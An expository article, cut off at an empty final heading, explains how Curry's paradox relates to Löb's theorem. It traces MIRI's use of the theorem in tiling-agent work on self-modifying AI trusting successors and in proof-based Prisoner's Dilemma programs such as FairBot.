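# Curry's Paradox and Löb's Theorem in MIRI's Agent Foundations Research

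## From the Santa Claus sentence to a proof of Löb's theorem

Curry's paradox is an argument that seems to prove any claim from a sentence that refers to its own truth. In the everyday form, the sentence is "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", and half a dozen steps of ordinary reasoning lead from it to the conclusion that Santa Claus exists. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, concerns what a mathematical system can prove about its own proofs. Replacing "true" with "provable" in the paradox, and accounting for what that changes, turns the flawed argument into a valid proof of the theorem.

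The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose research and public outreach aim to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence. According to its *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's agent foundations research was meant to supply the basic concepts and theory that engineers would need to make smarter-than-human systems reliably serve human interests. MIRI researchers used Curry's paradox to explain Löb's theorem. They also used the theorem to study whether an agent can trust a successor that reasons the way it does, and whether programs that read each other's code can cooperate.

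### Santa Claus in six steps

The Santa Claus sentence, S, is "If S is true, then Santa Claus exists." The derivation below follows Lionel Shapiro and Jc Beall's *Curry's Paradox* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2017), which uses "time is infinite" in place of "Santa Claus exists."

1. Suppose that S is true.
2. Then things are as S describes them: if S is true, then Santa Claus exists. (This step goes from "S is true" to S.)
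3. So, under the supposition, Santa Claus exists. (Modus ponens: from "A" and "if A, then B", infer B.)
4. Therefore, if S is true, then Santa Claus exists. (Conditional proof: whoever derives B from the supposition A may drop the supposition and assert "if A, then B".)
5. Line 4 is S itself, so S is true. (This step goes from S to "S is true".)
6. Santa Claus exists. (Modus ponens again, on lines 4 and 5.)

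The argument would work with any claim in place of the one about Santa Claus. It needs two rules of logic and two principles about truth, one for inferring S from "S is true" and one for inferring "S is true" from S. Together the two principles make up what logicians call the T-schema: "X" is true if and only if X. The argument also relies, less visibly, on a rule called contraction, which allows line 3 to use the supposition twice, once to derive the conditional that S states and once to satisfy its antecedent. Some philosophers blame this rule for the paradox.

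Haskell Curry published the first modern version of the paradox in 1942, as an attack on certain formal theories of properties. The version about truth came later, from Löb's work. Löb ended his 1955 paper with the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", and remarked that the resulting paradox doesn't use the word "not", unlike the liar paradox ("This sentence is not true"). The referee he credited, Leon Henkin, had noticed that Löb's method of proof also produces a paradox in plain English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Curry's Paradox* quote Johan van Benthem, who found it odd that a theorem about provability had given rise to a paradox about truth, when Gödel had turned a known paradox about truth into a theorem about provability.

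Teachers of logic have since reversed the order, starting with the paradox and moving to the theorem. The Open Logic Project's textbook introduces Löb's proof with "a clever proof that Santa Claus exists", as does the text through which many people around MIRI first encountered the theorem.

### A sentence that contains its own recipe

That text is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, from August 2008. Yudkowsky is a co-founder of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. In the blog post introducing the guide, he wrote that he and Marcello Herreshoff wanted to see the truth of the theorem at a glance, and he added in parentheses that the result might be an issue for self-modifying AIs.

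The cartoon's main character is "our friend PA", short for Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA has symbols for addition and multiplication but none for sentences, proofs or truth, so it at first seems impossible to write anything like the Santa Claus sentence in it.

Kurt Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores a text file as one long string of digits. The claim that a given number codes a correct proof of a given formula then becomes a claim about arithmetic, which can be written as a formula of PA. The notation □X stands for the arithmetical statement that a proof of X exists in PA. Written out in full, □X is very long because it contains a numerical encoding of PA's axioms and rules of inference.

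The next step is self-reference. PA has no word for "this", but a sentence of PA can contain instructions for constructing that whole sentence. For any claim C, let F(x) be the formula "If PA proves the sentence that results from putting the number x into formula number x, then C." F is itself a formula, so it has a code number, n. Putting n into F gives F(n), a sentence about the result of putting n into formula number n. Since formula number n is F, that result is F(n) itself. F(n) therefore refers to itself using only ordinary arithmetic.

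This F(n) is the Löb sentence L. PA proves that L is equivalent to □L → C, or "If L is provable, then C." Yudkowsky calls the Santa Claus sentence a "paradoxical analogue" of L, and says that L is not paradoxical because it concerns proof within a system, not truth. His guide never mentions Curry, so readers who know the argument only from the guide know it as the Santa Claus sentence. Constructing L does not show whether PA proves it. The mathematician Andrew Critch later found L confusing enough to want a proof without it.

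Three rules govern the box.

- Necessitation: if PA proves X, then PA proves □X. Someone who has a proof of X can have PA check it, since the check is only a long calculation.
- Distribution: PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). Put a proof of X → Y together with a proof of X, add one use of modus ponens, and the result is a proof of Y.
- Inner necessitation: PA proves □X → □□X. This is necessitation again, with the argument for it carried out inside PA.

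### Ten steps to 1 + 2 = 5

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □C → C, then PA proves C. The assumption that PA proves □C → C is Löb's hypothesis. It is easy to confuse with the Löb sentence L, which is equivalent to □L → C, because the two formulas differ by one letter.

Let C be "1 + 2 = 5", the guide's example. Löb's hypothesis is then that PA proves "If PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5." The table shows what follows from this hypothesis, which looks harmless because PA does not prove false sums. PA proves every line in the middle column.

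| Step | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □L ↔ □(□L → C) | construction of L |
| 2 | □C → C | Löb's hypothesis |
| 3 | □(□L → C) → (□□L → □C) | distribution |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □C) | chaining 1 and 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | inner necessitation |
| 6 | □L → □C | 4 and 5, with □L used twice |
| 7 | □L → C | chaining 6 and 2 |
| 8 | □(□L → C) | necessitation, on 7 |
| 9 | □L | modus ponens, on 1 and 8 |
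| 10 | C, that is, 1 + 2 = 5 | modus ponens, on 7 and 9 |

Step 1 needs a short proof. PA proves L → (□L → C), so necessitation gives □(L → (□L → C)), and distribution then gives □L → □(□L → C). Applying necessitation and distribution to the other half of the equivalence gives the converse.

Steps 3 to 6, the main part of the proof, show that if L is provable, so is C. Suppose PA proves L. Since L is equivalent to □L → C, PA also proves □L → C. And because L has a proof, PA can prove that it has one, which gives a proof of □L. Combining these two results gives a proof of C. This argument works for every C and doesn't use Löb's hypothesis.

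The proof uses the hypothesis only in step 7, to get from □C to C. The rest of the argument parallels the Santa Claus derivation. PA has proved □L → C, which is equivalent to L, so PA proves L. It therefore also proves □L, and C follows.

Nobody has used the theorem to prove 1 + 2 = 5, because nobody has proved its hypothesis for that C. If someone did, PA would be inconsistent. For other choices of C, the result is only surprising. Yudkowsky uses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone who proved in PA that "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is correct" could turn that into a PA proof of the conjecture itself, so the conditional is as hard to prove as the conjecture, even though it looks more modest.

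Löb was trying to answer a different question, which Henkin had posed in 1952. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, and if PA is consistent, PA does not prove it. Henkin asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability is provable. Since PA proves □H → H, it follows from Löb's theorem that PA proves H.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also follows from Löb's theorem. Let C be a contradiction, written ⊥. Then □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA does not prove a contradiction, i.e. that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves its own consistency, then it proves ⊥ and is therefore inconsistent. The example of 1 + 2 = 5 was essentially the same theorem, because PA refutes 1 + 2 = 5 and would be inconsistent if it also proved it.

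*Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq* (Bailitis, Kirst and Forster, 2025) verifies Löb's theorem in two proof-checking programs, Rocq and Isabelle. The Rocq proof assumes the three rules for the box. The Isabelle proof adds only about a hundred lines to Lawrence Paulson's earlier proof of such rules for a theory of finite sets. Starting from nothing takes far more work, and the complete formal proof of Gödel's theorem that Coquand (2026) had the language model Claude write, in *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic*, came to roughly 50,000 lines.

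### Why one is a paradox and the other a theorem

Both derivations use the same logic, so the difference must lie between "true" and "provable". The step from "X is true" to X holds for every X, and the Santa Claus derivation uses it at line 2 without any further assumption. The corresponding step for PA would be □X → X. These statements, one for each X, make up the soundness schema, which expresses that whatever PA proves is true.

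PA does not prove □X → X for every X. If it did, Löb's hypothesis would hold for every C, and by the theorem PA would prove every C, including 1 + 2 = 5. PA does prove □X → X whenever it proves X, since a conditional follows trivially from its second half. Löb's theorem adds that there are no other cases. The premise that is automatic in the paradox must therefore be a hypothesis in the theorem, and if PA is sound, it never proves that hypothesis for a false C.

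The return step, from X to "X is true", also changes. With truth, we can take it anywhere, even inside a supposition. With provability, the step is necessitation, which applies only when PA has proved X. This restriction doesn't affect the Santa Claus argument, which takes the return step at line 5, after dropping its supposition, but it matters a good deal for the guide's puzzle below.

Every logical move in the paradox also occurs in the proof of Löb's theorem, where mathematicians accept it, so the standard diagnosis is to reject the unrestricted T-schema. Alfred Tarski's theory of truth restricts the schema with a hierarchy of languages. Each level has a truth predicate for the sentences of the level below but none for its own, so the argument from the Santa Claus sentence can't be carried out at any level.

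Graham Priest, in *Inference* (2021), thinks this understates the problem the theorem poses. Those who restrict the T-schema hold that some of its instances are not true, whereas the instances of □X → X are all true if the axioms of arithmetic are. PA just fails to prove most of them. Priest adds that they seem true by the meaning of "prove", since to prove something is to establish it. A system of axioms is supposed to capture the truths of its subject, so there ought to be an arithmetic that proves the whole soundness schema. The proof of Löb's theorem must fail somewhere in such an arithmetic, or everything would be provable. Since that proof has the same structure as Curry's argument, Priest expects both to fail for the same reason.

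He sees two candidates to give up, contraction and modus ponens. Giving up contraction would block step 6 of Löb's proof and line 3 of the Santa Claus derivation, but he suspects that much of ordinary number theory would be lost too. He argues that giving up modus ponens is more promising. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction doesn't imply everything, and some A may be both true and false. For such an A, "if A, then B" holds whatever B is, because it is read in the usual mathematical way as "not A, or B". Modus ponens can therefore lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Some arithmetics with such a logic prove every truth about the natural numbers and the full soundness schema. They also prove some contradictions, including both Gödel's sentence and its negation. It is unknown whether they prove Henkin's sentence H.

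The usual reply is that Gödel had already shown that a consistent arithmetic can't prove every truth, and that some instances of □X → X are among the truths it can't prove. Priest grants that this is one way to see it, but says that more is at stake. His observation about the disanalogy seems right on inspection of the two schemas, since the instances of □X → X are true even when they can't be proved, while the other schema fails for some sentences. The expectation that a good axiom system should prove its own soundness is a much weaker argument, because most logicians take Gödel's and Löb's results as the reason to abandon that expectation. In any case, the proposal is to replace PA. PA as it stands has both contraction and modus ponens, so the ten steps of the proof go through.

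### The guide's proof that 2 = 1

Yudkowsky closed his blog post with a puzzle. The deduction theorem, a basic result about classical logic, states that if adding a hypothesis H to the axioms makes F provable, then the original axioms prove H → F. Löb's theorem states that whenever we have □C → C, we can prove C. Apply the one to the other and, for every C, we get

(□C → C) → C.

In classical logic, (X → Y) → Y implies "if not X, then Y". So the line above yields "if C is not provable, then C", which means that every statement without a proof is true. Since there is no proof that 2 = 1, it follows that 2 = 1.

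The error comes before the last line. If C is "2 = 1", adding □C → C as an axiom only adds the claim that PA does not prove 2 = 1. If PA's axioms are true, so is this one, and true axioms cannot prove 2 = 1. So C cannot follow from the added hypothesis, and there is no derivation of C to which the deduction theorem could apply.

Yudkowsky also asked exactly which of the ten steps fails, and readers worked on the question for some time in the comments on *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*. One of them, Larry D'Anna, wrote the proof out in symbols with □C → C as a bare hypothesis. Steps 1 to 7 still hold, and step 7 gives □L → C. Step 8 then puts a box in front of this result. The box means "provable in PA", but the result depends on PA *plus the hypothesis*, so necessitation does not apply. Yudkowsky confirmed that the answer was step 8.

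Hakli and Negri (2010), in *Does the deduction theorem fail for modal logic?*, state the general restriction that necessitation applies only to premises that depend on no assumptions. Similarly, in school algebra, we can't conclude that every number is even just because we have supposed that x is even.

Redefining the box to cover proofs from PA plus the hypothesis would not save the argument. Step 8 would then be valid, but step 7 would not, because it would need "if the enlarged system proves C, then C", and the hypothesis covers only proofs in PA.

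The correct way to write Löb's theorem as a single formula keeps a box on both sides:

□(□C → C) → □C.

PA proves Löb's theorem for every sentence C. When C is "2 = 1", the theorem implies only that if PA does not prove 2 = 1, then PA also does not prove "if PA proves 2 = 1, then 2 = 1".

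## Why an agent cannot prove its own reasoning sound

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □X → X only if it proves X. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that this limit blocks a natural way for one machine to decide whether to build another.

Their paper is *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Yudkowsky's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes it as an early draft that the two had refined at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. They treat self-modification as a special case of building a successor, since an agent that rewrites its own code in effect builds a new agent and hands control to it. A tiling agent is one whose decision rule approves building agents of very similar design with the same goal, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Löb sentence a non-paradoxical analogue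 of the Santa Claus paradox, as the *Cartoon Guide* had done. The rest of their argument uses Löb's theorem but not the paradox.

### The parent and the successor

Suppose a parent agent, A1, is considering whether to build a successor, A0, to achieve a goal, G. Each agent takes an action only after finding a proof in PA that the action leads to G. A realistic agent would need a richer system than PA to reason about the physical world, but Löb's theorem applies to richer systems too. A1 must therefore prove that building A0 leads to G before it does so, and it can complete most of that proof.

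1. From A0's code, A1 proves that A0 takes an action b only if A0 has found a proof that b leads to G.
2. So if A0 takes b, then □X, where X is "b leads to G".
3. So if A0 takes b, then b leads to G.

The step from line 2 to line 3 needs □X → X. A1 can prove this implication for a particular b only if it can prove X, which means showing directly that b leads to G. A1 therefore has no general proof that A0's actions lead to G, so it doesn't build A0. This is the Löbian obstacle, and it arises even when A0 is an exact copy of A1.

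In the interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Fallenstein, who attended the MIRI workshops, explained why the missing step looks harmless from outside the system. We trust the proofs in whatever system the AI uses, or we would have programmed it to use a different one, so it seems that the AI should be able to trust them too.

In an example from the 2013 paper, two registers are supposed to hold numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12. The right numbers earn $20, leaving the registers alone earns $0, and wrong numbers cost $1000. A1 could build an A0 that writes a pair of numbers only after proving that the pair meets both conditions, and most people would build it without hesitation. But A1 has to rule out the loss, which includes ruling out that A0 writes 3 and 5. If A0 did write them, PA would have proved that 3 × 5 = 12.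 A1 can easily prove that 3 × 5 is not 12, but it needs to prove that PA doesn't prove 3 × 5 = 12, which amounts to proving that PA is consistent.

A1 could find the answer, 2 and 6, itself or run A0's search in advance, but either would defeat the purpose of building A0. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff exclude such solutions with what they call the Vingean principle, after the science fiction author Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, a parent should be able to approve a successor without knowing in advance what the successor will do, because otherwise no agent could build one smarter than itself.

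### Weaker and weaker successors

An agent with a stronger system can approve a successor with a weaker one. Let T0 be PA, let T1 be PA plus the soundness schema for PA, and let T2 be T1 plus the soundness schema for T1. An agent that uses T1 can take the step to line 3 when its successor uses T0. By Löb's theorem again, it can't do so when its successor uses T1, but an agent that uses T2 can. In this way an agent with T10 can build one with T9, and so on down to the eleventh agent, which has only PA and can't approve a successor that uses PA.

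Starting with a stronger system only delays the point at which an agent can approve no more successors. Suppose we combine T0, T1, T2 and all the rest into a single system, which logicians would label with the infinite ordinal ω. An agent using this system can approve a successor with T1,000,000, or with any other number, but it has to pick some number, and each later successor must use a lower one. Larger ordinals don't help, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. An AI meant to improve itself would also be giving up some of its mathematics with each rewrite.

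### An endless chain with one false theorem

A good way around the obstacle would allow an endless chain of successors, none weaker than its parent. The axioms would be true, and the parent could conclude that its successors will achieve the goal itself, rather than concluding something weaker.

Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of systems S0, S1, S2 and so on, each of which proves the soundness schema for the next. Simply giving each system that schema as axioms would make all of them inconsistent, so the schemas need a condition. In one version, each system Sn gets the soundness schema for the next system on the condition that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. For any particular n, PA can check this condition by calculation. So if ZFC is consistent, each system proves that the next one is sound, and an agent that uses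 S0 can build one that uses S1, which can build one that uses S2, and so on without end.

The flaw is that every system in the chain also proves that one of these conditions fails, that is, that ZFC is inconsistent. This follows from Löb's theorem. Let B be the claim that some condition fails, and suppose that PA proves "every system in the chain proves B". Then S0 proves that S1 proves B. If the condition on 0 holds, S0 can use its soundness schema to infer B, and if it doesn't hold, B is true anyway. So S0 proves B, and the same argument works for S1, S2 and the others. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if "every system in the chain proves B" is provable in PA, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that every system in the chain proves B.

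B is false if ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe. It also keeps the chain from collapsing. If a condition failed at some number, the system with that number would have no usable soundness schema, and the chain would be an ordinary finite countdown to PA. Each system in the chain thus proves that the chain is finite, although it is endless.

An agent with a false theorem of this kind can make real mistakes. Suppose someone offers it a machine that will search for a contradiction in ZFC and start working on G once it finds one. The agent can prove that the search will succeed, so it may well accept the machine and wait forever. Herreshoff's chain also fails to meet the second condition, because each system is slightly weaker than the one before.

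### Safe for κ steps

Fallenstein's workaround keeps the axioms true. It uses one system for all the agents, PA with an extra symbol κ (kappa) that stands for some unspecified whole number, 0 or larger. The new axioms resemble the soundness schema, except that they lower κ by one:

if κ > 0 and the system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The axioms are true whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they are vacuously true. If κ is 1, they mean that whatever the system proves about κ holds for 0, which is correct because the axioms are true when κ is 0. By the same reasoning, they are true when κ is 2, and so on.

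Each agent now acts only if it has proved that its action is safe for κ steps. Suppose a parent is deciding whether to build a successor that follows this rule. If the successor acts, it has proved that its action is safe for κ steps. From this, the axioms let the parent conclude only that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Building the successor takes one step, and 1 + (κ − 1) = κ, so the parent has proved that building the successor is safe for κ steps, and it approves. The successor can approve its own successor by the same proof, and so can every agent after it.

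This meets the first three conditions: the chain is endless, every agent uses the same system, and the axioms are true. It falls short on the fourth because the system can't prove even that κ is greater than 0. If it could, the new axioms would reduce to the plain soundness schema for any statement that doesn't mention κ, and Löb's theorem rules that schema out for a consistent system. So the agent can't rule out that κ is 0, in which case "safe for κ steps" guarantees nothing. A human observer who can see that the axioms hold for every value of κ may conclude that the agents are safe for a thousand steps or a billion. But the agents can't reach that conclusion the same way, and the question was whether an agent could trust its own successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff accordingly presented these methods as technical workarounds that only partly address the underlying puzzles.

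### Would a real AI run into this?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said they did not expect the difficulty to prevent anyone from building AI. It interested them more because it showed that nobody had a formal account of how an agent could approve a copy of itself, which a sensible agent should be able to do.

Fallenstein also called proof-based agents a toy model, but gave Muehlhauser two reasons to expect the work to be relevant anyway. First, Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results about self-reference, along with Tarski's theorem on truth and Turing's on the halting problem. Similar arguments apply to simple ways of reasoning with probabilities, so she doubted that uncertainty alone would make the problem disappear. Second, if an AI is to keep its goals through billions of rewrites, the risk in each rewrite must be tiny. A risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough for a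 99% chance of overall success. Nobody can establish such a figure by experiment, because it depends on how the AI will behave once it is far more powerful than anything we can simulate. Formal proof was the only method she knew of that could give such confidence. The proof would be about an ideal computer, with error correction used to handle faults in real hardware.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, objected in the comments on Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*. He wrote that people predict their own future behaviour reasonably well, and that he had yet to see why an AI should be different. He also pointed out that researchers in program analysis routinely prove facts about software, even though the general problem is undecidable. An AI can choose a successor that is easy to analyse. For example, it might divide the possible states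 of the world into finitely many regions and prove that the successor never moves from a good region to a bad one. He thought MIRI had seen a naive strategy fail and started developing a whole branch of logic to rescue it, when it should have looked for a less naive strategy in the existing literature.

Paul Christiano replied that even if people manage such predictions, no known formal framework captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality." Fallenstein answered that Steinhardt had the wrong theorem in mind. Undecidability means that no method works for all programs, and she agreed that this leaves plenty of useful cases. But the Löbian obstacle affects the case we care about, a successor that relies on its own proofs. She asked Steinhardt to imagine a long line of AIs in which number 999,999 builds number 1,000,000 on principles that we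 don't understand. Neither we nor the first AI could check the last one's code in detail. We would have to argue that it is safe because its builder builds only safe AIs, and this argument requires trusting the builder's proofs.

Steinhardt still wanted a concrete case in which the obstacle causes trouble. Fallenstein could offer only toy models, because nobody could write down a general AI that operates in the real world. She said she would partly change her mind if someone argued convincingly that a human mind running on a computer could safely modify itself many times using ordinary human reasoning.

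Fallenstein seems to be right about the logic. Steinhardt's regions work as long as someone can analyse the successor directly, which the Vingean principle rules out. Fallenstein's case for practical relevance is weaker, because it assumes that only formal proof can provide enough confidence. The main evidence for this assumption was that she knew of no other method.

More recent work distinguishes the two kinds of limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) is about computability, in particular what a program can verify about a proposed change to itself, and treats the Löbian obstacle as a related difficulty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the obstacle rules out full certification of a successor, and requires only approximate trust over a limited period.

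### Probability instead of proof

Löb's theorem can still apply to an agent that doesn't rely on formal proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) notes that the box can stand for "the agent knows that", and that the theorem still holds if knowledge meets the same conditions as provability.

Probability need not meet the conditions that Löb's theorem requires of provability, as Stuart Armstrong observed in April 2013. Suppose we replace "is provable" with "has a probability of at least 90%", and a system can reason about its own probabilities. The system can refute 1 + 2 = 5, and it can prove that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. So it proves that 1 + 2 = 5 has a probability below 90%. It therefore also proves "if 1 + 2 = 5 has a probability of at least 90%, then 1 + 2 = 5", because the first half is false. This is the counterpart of Löb's hypothesis,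 but the system doesn't prove that 1 + 2 = 5. Peano arithmetic can't prove the corresponding statement about provability this way, because it can't prove that 1 + 2 = 5 has no proof.

In a probabilistic system of this kind, the proof of Löb's theorem fails at inner necessitation, the rule that takes □X to □□X. The system has access to its own probabilities only to within some error, which can be as small as we like but not zero. The proof therefore arrives at a conditional about a slightly higher probability than the one in the Löb sentence, and its last steps fail.

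Armstrong was working with a probabilistic logic that Christiano had designed with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post announcing the logic, Yudkowsky cautioned that the obstacle would not be resolved until someone produced a version that a computer could run and showed a self-modifying agent using it.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, try to turn Armstrong's observation into positive results. Their agents maximise expected utility without proving anything about their actions. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self when it has the chance. The agents follow Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), taking the action they would have wanted to commit to before they learned what situation they were in.

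The simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, a version of UDT that chooses its policy for every possible situation at once. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and is therefore equally good. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in a single choice has no later decisions to trust.

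UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, so it has to guess what it will do elsewhere. Suppose an agent must press a button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too and gets only $5. An agent with this weakness has a good reason to rewrite itself. One theorem assumes that no such coordination problems arise, which the paper calls "a bold and unjustifiable assumption."

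In their main theorem, the agent reasons about its own future decisions. It knows that it will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, but not which action the rule will select. It expects its later self to pick the best action available, so it would gain nothing by forcing a particular action and does not interfere.

This is very close to the argument that A1 wanted to make about A0, and no theorem blocks it here. But the trust comes from the assumptions. A self-modification may change only one other decision, and it may not force further self-modifications. The proof also assumes Faith in Joint Argmax, which roughly means that the agent values "whatever I will judge best" at least as highly as the best option it could name. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and acknowledges that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The proof also needs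 probabilities that refer to themselves. Christiano's logic could supply these, but nobody can compute them in practice.

The authors describe all of this as still a sketch, and for agents with limited computing power they offer only conjectures. They start from logical induction, a MIRI method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. Its early probabilities can be almost anything, so an agent would be unwise to do whatever it would have committed to at the start. It is also unclear what should count as an observation for an agent that changes its mind just by thinking longer.

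An undated follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes Faith in Joint Argmax by letting the agent's estimate be wrong by some amount ε. The error does not grow during the proof, so no self-modification looks better than the alternatives by more than ε. The agent would come to trust itself fully only if the error shrank to zero as the agent learned, uniformly across all the later decisions that a self-modification might change.

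## How Löb's theorem makes two programs cooperate

An agent that wants to approve its successor needs □X → X for many statements X, but by Löb's theorem it can prove □X → X only when it can also prove X itself. Two programs that read each other's code need only one statement of this form, where X says that both programs cooperate. Their programmers can write the code so that this statement provably holds, and by Löb's theorem it is then provable that both programs cooperate.

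The setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more point by defecting than by cooperating, so the standard advice for a single round is to defect. Two players who follow this advice each get 1 point, though they would each get 2 if both cooperated.

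Now suppose each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A player's choice of program can affect what the opponent does, so the argument for defecting is no longer conclusive.

### Copies and endless simulations

R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 independently proposed the same solution, a program now known as CliqueBot. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 2 each, and neither player can gain by switching, because CliqueBot defects against any other program, which then gets at most 1. Moshe Tennenholtz, who reproduced the result in 2004, called such a stable pair a program equilibrium.

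CliqueBot cooperates with very few programs. Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula in the theory of computable functions, so the two versions would defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to think of each one in advance.

Running the opponent's program and copying its move seems more natural, but this fails when both programs do it. The first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever outputs a move. The method does work against a program that always cooperates or always defects.

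### FairBot

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) replaced simulation with proof. The work came out of the April 2013 MIRI workshop where Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also refined their draft on tiling agents. In its announcement, *New Paper*, MIRI described the paper as essentially a shortened version of *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), from earlier that year. The two papers have the same six authors and the same main theorems, and the longer one adds a general theory of proof-based programs.

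LaVictoire and colleagues' basic program, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. FairBot's definition can mention FairBot by the same technique that lets the Löb sentence refer to itself. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. They call a program with this property unexploitable.

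The outcome is harder to predict when FairBot plays against itself. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, using a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a certain length. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect. Most of them expected a regress like the one in mutual simulation.

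FairBot cooperates with itself, and the proof is short. Let C be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot." FairBot's code guarantees that if PA proves C, then C is true. This is provable in PA from the code, so PA proves □C → C, where □C means "PA proves C." That is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so PA proves C, and both copies find the proof and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich, first showed this in an unpublished draft in 2012.

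This version of the proof relies on the two programs being the same, which LaVictoire and colleagues call "a tidy logical accident". Their second proof is for two FairBots with different code. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first." PA proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. (This is what the two programs' code does.)
2. If □A and □B, then A and B. (From line 1.)
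3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). (A proof of both statements yields a proof of each.)
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). (From lines 3 and 2.)
5. A and B. (Löb's theorem, applied to line 4.)

The proof depends on what the programs do, not how they are written, so a FairBot written in BASIC cooperates with one written in any other language. The two can also use different axioms. One could search for proofs in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other in PA plus the axiom that PA is *inconsistent*. These systems contradict each other, but both include PA, which is all the proof above requires.

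### Where the Santa Claus sentence went

LaVictoire and colleagues cite Löb's theorem but don't mention Curry's paradox. Their own proofs contain no self-referential sentence about truth or provability, because the self-reference is in the proof of Löb's theorem. For two FairBots, the Löb sentence L is equivalent to "If L is provable, then both FairBots cooperate." As in every proof of Löb's theorem, a proof of L would yield a proof that they cooperate. Their code makes them cooperate if there is such a proof. So if L is provable, they cooperate, which is what L states. This proves L, so they cooperate.

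This is the Santa Claus argument with "provable" in place of "true" and cooperation in place of Santa Claus. The second change matters as much as the first, because a programmer can easily write a program that cooperates if cooperation is provable, whereas a proof that Santa Claus exists could not bring him into existence.

### Why the argument doesn't prove defection

The same argument doesn't work for defection. For that, PA would have to prove "if PA proves that the FairBots defect, then they defect." But a proof of defection has no effect on a FairBot, which defects only when there is *no* proof of cooperation. A proof of defection rules out a proof of cooperation only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency. Barasz and colleagues note in a footnote that the "positive criterion for action" breaks the symmetry between the two outcomes.

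We can check this explanation against a program with the opposite criterion, which Critch and colleagues call CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". It defects if it finds a proof that the opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. Because a proof of defection causes CUPOD to defect, Löb's theorem should make two copies defect against each other. Critch and colleagues proved that they do, if they search through long enough proofs. CUPOD looks more generous than FairBot because it never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it, but two CUPODs get only 1 each, while two FairBots get 2 each.

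Critch and colleagues conjectured that when FairBot plays against CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. The obvious argument is that each program is the other with the two moves swapped, so they must make opposite moves, and FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects. This argument is incomplete because swapping the moves in the programs doesn't swap them in the system that checks the proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) closes the gap by building a proof system that treats "cooperate" and "defect" as interchangeable symbols. Swapping the symbols in any proof in this system gives another proof of the same length, so the conjecture holds for that system, whatever the limit on proof length. The proof assistant Lean has checked the argument.

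### PrudentBot

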